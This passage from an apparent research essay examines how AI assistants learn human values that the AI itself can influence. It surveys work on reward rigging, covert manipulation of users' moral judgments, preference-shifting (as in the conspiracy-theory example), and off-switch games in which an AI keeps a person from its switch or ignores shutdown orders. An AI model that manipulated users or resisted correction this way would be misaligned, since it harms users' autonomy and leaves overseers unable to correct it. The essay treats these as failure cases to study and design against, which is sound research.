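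With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the forum's questions, many of which concern values. Instructing the models to doubt their own opinions barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072. Debate reduced entrenchment more. In forecasting, where the outcomes are known, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions.

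A positive score could also come from good reasoning by a model that starts out too cautious. If the model assigns 0.7 to claims that deserve 0.9, good reasoning will push its opinions further in the direction they already leaned. The link between higher scores and worse forecasts counts against this explanation for forecasting, but nobody has a list of correct answers for the questions about values. A score of zero wouldn't prove that the reasoning was sound, since Persi's friend satisfies the martingale property while he misleads her.

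Entrenchment may also depend on the task. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a small model's answers to common-sense questions drifted over roughly the first five rounds of sampling and then settled. Those questions have agreed answers, and He and colleagues also found the least entrenchment where answers can be checked. Their experiment cost $1,500 in total, so repeating it on current models would be cheap.

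If an assistant has this fault, its forecasts of Ana's views will be too extreme. Suppose she leans slightly against eating fish, and the assistant simulates a year of reflection for her. It may report that she would end up firmly opposed, when it has only exaggerated her starting point. Someone who leaned slightly the other way would get the opposite report, and each report would seem to show what that person's own rule implies.

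### A study that could separate the three views

Suppose researchers follow several thousand people for ten years. At the start they ask everyone how wrong various things are, including eating fish. They also ask how people would respond to evidence they haven't seen, such as a good study showing that fish feel pain. Each year they randomly choose who receives which evidence and arguments, and then they ask again. They would have to repeat some questions within a few days to measure how much each person's answers vary when nothing has happened. They should also ask both on the spot and after people have had time to think, because, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out, the two judgments can differ systematically.

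It is harder to ask people beforehand how they would respond to an argument than how they would respond to evidence. To ask Ana about the comparison between the dog and the cod, the researchers would have to describe it, and then she would have heard the argument. They could instead compare her with people who gave similar answers at the start and then heard the argument.

Ana's actual response may differ from the one she predicted even if her rule never changed. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) showed this with two bags of coloured balls. A computer picked one of the bags at random and drew a ball from it. Some participants saw the ball's colour and then estimated the probability that it came from each bag. Others gave their estimates for both possible colours before they saw the ball. The correct answers were the same for both groups, but the estimates made beforehand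 were a third further from the correct answers, mainly because people drew weaker conclusions from evidence they only imagined. The task didn't involve values, and there was no time for a rule to change.

So the study needs a comparison group who receive the evidence a few minutes after they predict their response. Suppose their responses differ from their predictions by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the difference is also 10 points for people who receive the evidence five years later, there is no sign that their rule has changed. If it is 30 points, the other 20 need an explanation.

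Yudkowsky never said that people can foresee what their rule implies, so their failure to predict their own revisions wouldn't refute him. A fairer test of the fixed-rule view is to fit a model to how each person revises her judgments during the first few years, freeze it, and measure how well it predicts her later revisions, given what she has read and heard. On the fixed-rule view, a good enough model should be about as accurate in the tenth year as in the fourth. On the open-rule view, its accuracy will decline, especially for people who have acquired new ideas, and those people will often stand by the revisions it failed to predict.

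The researchers could also test this by varying the order of the arguments. Half the participants would hear argument A in the first year and argument B in the fifth, and the other half would hear them in reverse. If the two halves end up with the same judgments, that supports the idea that both were working out one answer. If they still disagree years after everyone has heard both arguments, and neither half thinks it has made a mistake, the successive-values view looks better, at least for that judgment.

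None of these results would be conclusive. A model might lose accuracy because people revised their rules or because it was too crude, and the researchers could tell which only by trying better models. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also still applies, so somebody has to assume which changes were mistakes. But the study could show how much of the change in people's judgments follows from a steady way of responding to evidence and argument. If most of it does, an assistant could forecast Ana's later judgments fairly well without settling the philosophical dispute. This might well vary by question, with a steady pattern for fish and none for kidneys.

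Retaining participants would be difficult. Only 132 of the 1,410 people in Keswani and colleagues' study completed all five sessions over eight days. Researchers would also have to record what people discuss with chatbots, because *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the effects of short conversations were still measurable two weeks later.

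## Learning from judgments that the AI can influence

Ana's assistant is a chatbot too. It learns what she values by talking to her, and what it says can change the judgments it is trying to learn. It may even have an incentive to change them.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces an AI's motive to influence the judgments it learns from to a difference between learning facts and learning values. An AI needs some provisional values while it learns, or it would have no reason to do anything, and those values affect how it learns others. If it can predict how people will answer a question, it can choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word the question to get the answer its provisional values favor.

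Armstrong's example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an AI that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It gives each goal a credence of 0.5, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. A cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is the right goal, and a death is worth 1 if killing people is. Before it acts, the AI can ask its programmer which goal is right.

A crudely designed AI judges its future actions by its present, divided values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths. Asking therefore has an expected value of 1, less than 1.5, so the AI doesn't ask.

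A better design scores each outcome by the values the AI will have by then. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the AI asks. But suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cake, and it can make just one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split between cake and death, and three deaths still score 1.5. So it doesn't ask and kills three people, although it knows what the programmer would have said. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have asked.

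### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's first remedy is a condition called *conservation of expected ethics*. For every candidate goal u and every action a that the AI could take,

expected later credence in u, if the AI does a = present credence in u

This is the martingale property applied to goals, except that it must hold whatever the AI does. The AI can still learn, since asking the programmer may move its credence in cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it thinks the two answers are equally likely. But if it knows the programmer will say "cake", it must already be certain of cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

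Armstrong found a gap in this condition straight away. Suppose the AI can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Its credence is split evenly between cake and death, so it plans to make three of whichever is easier, for a score of 1.5. If a reliable person is about to tell it that the right goal is the harder one, it would rather not hear, because it could then score only 1. But the condition is still met, because cake and death are equally likely to be the harder one, so hearing this leaves the AI's credence in cake at 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must also hold given any particular fact, such as that cakes are easy to make.

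The original condition permits worse things than refusing to listen. Stuart Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), a short online post, lists several ways for an AI to find out what people want, all of which conserve expected ethics. The AI can ask casually, ask emphatically, or build a robot that predicts each person's answer and then rewires them to give the opposite one. A commenter added that the condition is roughly what Arntzenius calls weak Desire Reflection, so that principle has the same problem.

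Suppose half the people in an office want tea and half want coffee, but the AI doesn't know who wants which, so its credence that any given person wants tea is 0.5. It switches everyone's taste, asks them what they would like, and serves it. The switch doesn't change the credence in tea that the AI expects to have, on average, after asking, which is still 0.5 for each person. Yet everyone is served a drink they would have refused before the switch, even though it is the one they asked for.

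The AI could easily have a reason to do this. For example, before looking at any cups, it might hear that someone has already poured the drinks and got every order backwards. Changing the people may then be less work than changing the cups.

Persi's friend had the same problem, since Persi could mislead her even though her credence was right on average. Armstrong's stronger condition does rule out the switch, provided that "Maria wanted tea this morning" counts as one of the facts. Given that fact, the AI would end up certain of tea if it left Maria alone and certain of coffee if it didn't, so its action would change what it expects to conclude. This suggests asking what a learner's conclusion depends on, as well as what it is on average.

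### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) make that distinction precise for an AI that learns its goal while pursuing it. They define a learning process as a function that takes the full record h of what the AI has done and observed and assigns a probability to each candidate goal R.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule, settled independently of what the AI does, gives the probability of each goal in each way the world might be, w, and the AI uses its record only to work out which w it is in:

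P(R given h) = the sum, over all w, of P(R given w) × P(w given h)

Otherwise it is *influenceable*. The process is *riggable* if the AI's choice of plan can change the average goal it expects to end up with, and *unriggable* if not.

The running example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. She asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so becoming a banker scores 10 if she adopts that goal, while becoming a doctor scores only 1 if she adopts that one. Whether she can steer her own education depends on what she believes about her parents.

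| What the child believes | Her learning process |
|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Riggable |

If her parents agree, she only learns something that was already settled. If she is certain that they disagree, she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle case, both parents are equally likely to recommend banking, so she can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", her process makes the correct career depend on which parent she asks, so no rule based only on the world can determine which career is correct.

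Riggable learning can be wasteful. Suppose the child knows her parents disagree, and that she loses 1 point by asking her mother, whichever career is right.

| | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right | Goal she ends up with | Score by that goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask her father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking her father is better by 1 point on either goal, but she asks her mother because she compares 9 with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never accepts a certain loss on every candidate goal. A riggable learner might avoid such a loss with its existing goals, but there is always a way to relabel those goals so that it would accept one.

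This resembles a Dutch book, except that nobody has to offer the child any bets. She chooses the loss herself, and it looks worthwhile when judged by the goal she will have afterwards.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. The reverse holds only in a weaker sense. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour, if they may describe the world in as much detail as they like. An AI can still gain by changing its goal when the process is unriggable, as another of their cases shows. An AI is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, it can reverse which side it will want to win, but not which side it will play. Its expected goal is half white and half black in either case, so the process is unriggable.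 But losing is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses its goal and loses on purpose.

The theorem implies that some uninfluenceable learner would also throw the game. Building it requires treating how the coin lands after a reversal and how it lands without one as two separate facts about the world, then attaching peculiar goals to them. So uninfluenceability alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the rule that connects facts to goals also has to be right.

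### Settling the rule in advance

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general way to make a process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. If an AI is told to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If the goal will be written an hour from now, the AI can write it itself. But the AI could instead pursue whatever goal *would have been* written if nobody had switched it on. It could still write its own goal in the envelope, but it wouldn't learn anything from that about what the goal would otherwise have been.

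The researchers tested this on simulated agents in a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a parent on either side. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn lowered the agent's score by 0.1. The father was closer, but the researchers defined the mother's answer about which goal to pursue as the correct one. An ordinary agent adopted the goal given by whichever parent it reached first. A counterfactual agent pursued the goal the mother would have given if it had walked straight to her.

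| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

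The second row shows the same problem as the example of the AI with the cakes. As long as the agent asks nobody, it continues to give the banker's values half weight, so it values the money at 5.

This is close to a commenter's proposed fix for Yudkowsky's programmer, which was to define his values by facts from before the AI began running. The counterfactual version is more flexible because it lets Ana keep changing her mind. Her assistant could aim at whatever she would have come to think if she had never installed it. But if she learned about the fish study from the assistant, she might never have heard of it otherwise, and then her change of mind wouldn't count. The assistant would also have to estimate the opinions of an Ana who doesn't exist, and nobody could check the estimate by asking her.

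Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires that "much be sorted out rigorously in advance". Even an instruction to "ask a parent" must define asking and parent, or the AI can choose the definitions that suit it. A designer who wants to remove the AI's motive for manipulation must therefore write down, once, how facts about people determine what they value, which the fixed-rule view says is possible. If the open-rule view is right, people will later want to revise that rule. The AI must then either ignore their revisions or, by accepting them, gain a reason to influence them.

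The assistant's rule has to stay fixed, but this doesn't show that Ana has a fixed rule. The assistant's rule could refer to "whatever standards Ana would have developed on her own", which leaves her standards free to change in ways nobody foresees. Even if people's rules for revising their judgments are open to change, that doesn't justify leaving the assistant's rule open too.

Armstrong's 2015 paper describes another solution, which suits the open-rule view better. Designers could make the AI *indifferent* to changes in its goals. It would wholeheartedly pursue one goal until an authorised change, then the new one, and it would gain nothing by hastening or preventing the switch. Such an AI would have no motive to steer Ana, but it would have no particular interest in getting her values right either. Armstrong also says that the AI should accept only the changes its designers programmed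 it to accept, since nobody would want it to accept illegitimate ones. The designers would still have to specify which changes are illegitimate.

### Rewards that change with the person

In the cases so far, the AI was uncertain about a goal and influenced the evidence for it. In practice, it may also influence the person who holds the goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. The Russian nobleman's wife faced a similar conflict between his earlier and later requests about his estates.

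Engineers usually model an AI's choices as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* by adding the person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything about her that affects how she would score a step, including her beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change her cognitive state. The same plan can then be best by one of her reward functions and terrible by another, and the mathematics doesn't determine which function to use.

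Suppose Bob's AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would now score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would score each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the second exposure cancels out the first and the total is positive from the third onwards, so the AI's best plan is to convert him.

Most people will think the converted Bob's opinion shouldn't count. But suppose that, with the same numbers, the AI instead gives piano lessons to a child who hates them at first and later can't imagine life without them. Many parents would say the AI should go by the later opinion. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to determine the right objective from the formal structure. Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour doesn't reveal what a person wants, and here even knowing everything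 she would want in every state isn't enough to decide what to do for her.

They compare eight objectives.

| Whose judgment the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please, as with Bob |
| Her final judgment | The AI can do anything to her that she ends up approving of |
| Her initial judgment | It can lock her in, and resist changes she makes for good reasons |
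| The judgments she would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her judgments develop | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| Hers at the next moment only | It can still gain from clickbait, and it plans badly |
| One judgment chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
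| All those she could come to have, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often the AI can do nothing |

Existing systems resemble some of these. A recommender that maximises clicks over time serves the user's judgment at each moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to serving the final judgment, because people rate an answer after reading it. The model can then get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out what they wouldn't like.

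Serving a person's initial judgment is less safe than it looks, because an AI that ignores later judgments can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, so the AI has changed his values as a side effect of serving them, but it keeps encouraging him because everything is going well by his original judgment.

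The fixed-rule view falls under "one judgment chosen as the correct one", the category in which Carroll and colleagues place Coherent Extrapolated Volition. They don't object to this approach if the right judgment is chosen. But choosing the right one is hard, and even an AI that serves the right judgment might turn the actual person against it, as happened with Derek.

The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. An AI's plan is *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have. The AI looks for the best plan that passes this test. This allows some influence, such as teaching that none of the person's possible selves would object to. But one possible self who strongly disagrees can veto everything. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the present Bob objects to any conspiracy theories.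 The test gives the same veto to a self that only a drug could produce, which seems too generous. Denying it the veto, however, requires deciding which selves are legitimate, which the proposal was supposed to avoid.

The model has no direct way to represent preferences about being influenced, which matters for Ana. Her objection to being drugged into her opinions can appear only as a low score for certain steps, and that score may change once the drug has worked. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the changes from one reward function to another. They are not despondent about the general result, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to help someone whose values are changing.

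Kanwal and Tran have since built on this model. They propose treating alignment as a control problem, in which the designer regulates how an AI affects a person's preferences over time. Those preferences should change in a way that stays coherent and well informed and that the person endorses on reflection. The AI's influence should stay within limits that exclude manipulation and leave her more capable of acting for herself. These aims are sensible, but each needs a definition before an AI can follow it, and the eight objectives were meant to work without a definition of manipulation.

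They also review evidence that suggests uninfluenceable learning is even harder. People often form their preferences when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by how many patients survive than by how many die, even though the outcomes are the same. Their preferences also depend on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. If preferences form this way, even an honest assistant that isn't trying to steer Ana affects what it learns by asking her.

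### Five minutes with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested how easily an AI can change moral judgments in 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes once more.

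The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. These were the average ratings:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved changed much less. They found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. The study takes this as a sign that they didn't notice the persuasion, but the evidence is rather indirect.

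The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. To check for drift, the researchers compared small-talk scenes that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Those ratings hadn't moved just after the conversation, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the small-talk ratings that had started high also fell, while the persuaded ones stayed roughly where they were. Some of the difference in the last column may therefore be drift, so the evidence for a lasting change is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one.

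The chatbot was instructed to make people stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm, lasting consequences and the duties of someone's role, and more lenient by bringing up motives, pressure and the chance to put things right. It raised these points as questions, in a neutral tone. A thoughtful friend might raise any of them, and an assistant would be doing much the same thing if it gave Ana the considerations it expected to move her and let her weigh them. The chatbot differed from a good friend mainly because it chose its points to push people in a particular direction and never revealed that direction.

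It's also unclear how much of the change was manipulation, because the participants didn't discuss the scene in the small-talk rounds. Some may have changed their judgments because discussing the scene led them to consider the manager's duties for the first time, and a balanced discussion might have changed their judgments just as much. If the same people had also discussed some scenes with a chatbot that presented both sides, the researchers could have estimated how much of the change came from just thinking about the scene.

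An assistant that learned from the later ratings would be unlikely to notice the problem from averages. The chatbot moved high ratings down and low ratings up, so with the right mixture of scenes the overall average would have stayed the same. This is a mild version of what happened with the tea and coffee.

### Moral learning and distorted judgment

The Hong Kong chatbot was instructed to persuade, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary assistants affect people's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read and classify the conversations.

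The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's own values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For value judgments, that potential exists when a user lets the AI make moral judgments for her, whether or not those judgments fit her own values.

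Conversations with a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality were rare, at 0.076 percent of the total. The figures for value judgments and for actions were lower, but both were above one in ten thousand. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

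The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. For instance, some users sent a message the AI had written for them and then said it hadn't sounded like them. The researchers detected no distorted value judgments, but they warn against reading much into this. Their method depended on the user expressing regret in the same conversation. Like Bob, someone whose values the AI had thoroughly changed wouldn't regret the change.

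A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated suggests that the pressure comes from users' approval. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than average to those in which they came to regret a judgment or an action. An AI that learned people's values from such ratings would learn to give verdicts, at least until the ratings reflected users' regret.

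This evidence does not prove a harmful incentive, because people who rate conversations may not be typical and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers to test a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing the answers that this model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

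The study gave its classifier instructions for distinguishing moral learning from distorted judgment. Under these instructions, an AI may help a user clarify her values by asking questions, offer several perspectives, suggest a way to think the question through, or reassure her in a crisis. A conversation is rated "none" if a user spends ten messages working out how to treat a friend in an abusive relationship while the AI asks what matters most to her. The rating is "mild" if she asks whether it was wrong to stop answering a man after three dates and the AI simply tells her it was. A single answer can be rated "moderate" if the stakes are high, as when an AI tells a student to give up art because her parents are right about engineering. The worst rating is for users who ask for moral verdicts in every part of their lives and say they trust the AI's judgment above their own.

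This line depends on how the AI speaks and how much the user defers to it, and hardly at all on whether the user's judgment improves. That is probably wise for a classifier, since a company that decided which of its users' moral opinions were improvements would be doing what the study warns about. But Sharma and colleagues assume that people have deeper values of their own, which each person must discover for herself. The fixed-rule view can make good sense of this assumption, whereas on the successive-values view, the only thing a new value could be untrue to may be the value it replaced.

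The line is also hard to apply to the kind of influence that worked in Hong Kong. If Ana's assistant told her bluntly that eating fish is wrong and gave her an excellent argument, the classifier might well flag the conversation. But the chatbot that persuaded people in Hong Kong gave no verdicts. It asked questions, suggested other perspectives and kept a neutral tone, so a classifier reading one of its transcripts could easily rate it "none". Detecting the influence would require knowing what the chatbot would have asked the same person if she had started with the opposite opinion.

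## What an AI would be built to do on each view

A designer who holds the fixed-rule view would give Ana's assistant fixed starting credences about which goals she might have, and a fixed way of reading what she says and does as evidence about those goals. The assistant then conditionalizes on whatever it observes. If both parts are right, it should get better at telling what she values, but if it misreads even one kind of signal, it can grow increasingly certain of something false.

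Suppose Ana says she wants to give up fish, and the assistant starts with a credence of 0.9 that she means it. She still buys her own dinner on Fridays, from a shop that sells mushroom pie and salmon. The assistant assumes someone who wants to eat fish picks the salmon on 90 percent of visits, and someone trying to give it up picks it on 30 percent. Each salmon purchase therefore triples the odds that she wants to eat fish.

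| Fridays with salmon | Odds, giving up fish to eating it | Credence that she wants to give it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1 to 81 | 0.01 |

But the shop runs out of pie by noon, and Ana gets there at six. She would have bought salmon whatever she wanted, so her purchases were no evidence of her preference, and the assistant's probability should still be 0.9. The assistant has conditionalized correctly, yet six more Fridays will make it more confident in a conclusion the purchases don't support.

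*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this kind of mistake, in which a robot is wrong about what a person could have chosen. In the most extreme case, the robot sees her choice as the worst possible one for her actual goal, so it updates strongly towards the opposite goal. Other mistakes do much less harm, so a designer who can't avoid mistakes entirely might lean towards the milder ones.

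Research differs on how much errors in an AI's model of people matter in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that none of the three standard models of human choice is robust to even a slight error about how actions lead to outcomes, or about how much people discount the future. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that a tiny error about people can produce a large error about their goals, but only in a contrived case unlikely to arise. In its experiments, better models of people reliably led to better estimates of what they wanted. That is encouraging if designers can keep improving the model, but once the assistant is in use, they can do so only if it lets them.

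### Why uncertainty might make an AI accept correction

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed a way to get an AI to let people stop it. If the AI wants to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are, it can learn about them from a person's attempt to stop it. In their *off-switch game*, the AI can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person decide. They proved that, by its own estimate, the AI never does worse by letting a rational person decide.

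Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, tests how much this depends on the AI understanding the person correctly. An assistant called Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel at once or ask her first. In one version, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90 percent chance that she approves, and then the booking is worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

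Now suppose that with probability ε her answer is the reverse of what she really prefers, perhaps because Rob misheard her or she is deceiving herself. If Rob has to abide by the answer, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2 percent, and Rob then books without asking. People misreport what they want more than 1.2 percent of the time.

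A less confident Rob keeps asking at higher values of ε. If the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, and by the same calculation Rob keeps asking until ε reaches about 31 percent. So Rob becomes less willing to let Alice decide as it becomes more confident about what she wants, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Rob might refuse to hear Alice's answer, or might listen and book anyway. A well-known theorem implies that free information never makes an agent worse off by its own estimate, but only if the agent is certain that it will conditionalize. An agent that suspects it might not can have good reason to refuse free information. Briggs distinguished this kind of self-doubt from incoherence. Neth expects advanced AI systems to have it, because exact conditionalization takes far too much computing in all but small problems.

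### Fully updated deference

After six Fridays, Ana notices what the assistant is ordering for the rest of the week and tells it to stop buying fish. Suppose the assistant assumes that a person who wants to give up fish would make this complaint 90 percent of the time, and that a person who wants to eat it would do so 5 percent of the time, out of guilt. Her complaint then multiplies the odds that she wants to give up fish by 18, from 1:81 to 18:81. That is a credence of only about 0.18, so the assistant keeps buying fish. If she complains again, it can attribute that to the same guilt and learn almost nothing more.

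An AI that defers to people only to learn from them has no reason of its own to defer once it expects to learn nothing more. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this general difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask, but it has no reason to let anyone stop it from making paperclips.

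The trouble can start before the AI has finished learning. Suppose an assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to want any of three diets. It could serve its best guess now, it could switch itself off and leave her to cook, or it could stay on and watch her for a month before cooking. Suppose also that the right diet, expertly cooked, is worth 10, a wrong one 0, and Ana's own cooking 6.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
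|---|---|
| Serves its best guess now | 3.3 |
| Lets her switch it off | 6 |
| Stays on, watches, then cooks | 9, allowing for the month's delay |

The third option gives the assistant a reason to keep Ana away from the switch. Without that option, the assistant would willingly let her switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that an AI with another way to get the same information might prefer to disable its off-switch, learn, and only then decide.

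If a designer made the assistant believe that it would never learn the answer by watching her, it would also learn nothing from her reaching for the switch. And if no observation could remove its uncertainty, the assistant would do whatever scores best on average, which amounts to having a fixed goal.

Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that if the assistant has worked out what Ana wants and cooks better than she does, switching it off would be a mistake by her own standards. They can add that the fault in the salmon case was the assumption about the shop, and that no design works well with false assumptions. This is true, but people want an off-switch mainly for cases in which an assumption is false and nobody has noticed, and an AI that accepts correction only if its assumptions are right doesn't help in those cases.

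If designers have starting credences that lead to the right values, they could also let a harmless system update on everything known about people, examine its conclusions, and only then give those values to a powerful one. Some also hope that the study of human decision-making can improve as fast as AI does, so that AI stays far from the point where it has nothing left to learn.

A different response is to hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders instead of relying on uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which a programmer has a 10 percent chance of getting one sign wrong in the AI's reward function. In half of those cases, the AI wrongly calculates that the person's orders are never worth following, so it ignores them all and causes a loss of 50. Its beliefs don't converge on the truth however much it observes. This 5 percent chance of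 losing 50 lowers the person's expected payoff by 2.5, and the person can never gain more than 2, so they do better not to play. If the AI is hard-coded to obey a shutdown order, the person can expect to gain 0.9.

Even this protection fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which someone could give the order. Carey would still rather depend on one small, checked piece of code than on every starting credence being right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives the AI a few separate goals besides its task, and proves that they are enough to make it accept shutdown in a one-round off-switch game. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects that ordinary training could also produce a stable habit of deferring, if it rewarded deference and penalised attempts to avoid shutdown.

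These additions fit the fixed-rule view well enough, because Ana's values may be a fixed rule that her assistant has misunderstood. But the reason for letting her correct the assistant then has to come from the designers' doubts about their own work, not from the assistant's theory of her values.

### Feedback about how to take feedback

Someone who holds the open-rule view would want Ana to be able to correct the assumption about the shop as well. In 2020 Demski set out what a system would need to learn this way, and called the task *learning normativity*. Demski compared it to how children learn a language. Nobody can write down all the rules of English, and every speaker a child hears makes mistakes. Yet children learn to tell correct usage from incorrect, even in their teachers' speech, and some end up speaking better than anyone who taught them.

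Demski asks for a learner that treats nothing as final, including feedback, ways of interpreting feedback, and the score it is trained to improve. Ana's assistant would need several abilities to learn this way.

- *Learning at every level.* Ana can say "no fish tonight", but also "don't judge what I want by what I buy", or "you take me too literally when I'm tired". What the assistant learns at one level should carry over to the others, since nobody could give it separate lessons for all of them.
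- *Uncertain feedback.* She can say that she is only fairly sure.
- *Reinterpretable feedback.* The assistant can change its mind about what she meant last month.
- *Feedback on the process.* She can object to how it reached an answer even when she likes the answer.

The third would have let the assistant correct its mistake about the Friday purchases. Once Ana mentions that the shop is always out of pie, the assistant can discard the six purchases as evidence and return to 0.9. The fixed learner could do the same if its designer had thought of empty shelves and given them some starting credence. The two designs differ only in how they handle possibilities that nobody thought of beforehand.

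Ana needs the last ability in case the AI manipulates her. If it wins her approval by flattering her, her ratings won't show that the flattery was a mistake, so she has to be able to say that winning approval that way is wrong.

Ordinary conditionalization handles such advice badly. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.3 in each of two flattering strategies that differ only in wording, and 0.4 in honest advice. When Ana rules out the first strategy, the assistant rescales the others, which raises honest advice to 0.57 but also raises the second flattering strategy to 0.43. A person would have understood that she meant both. Demski wants the learner to generalize from objections like hers, and wants how it generalizes to be open to objection too.

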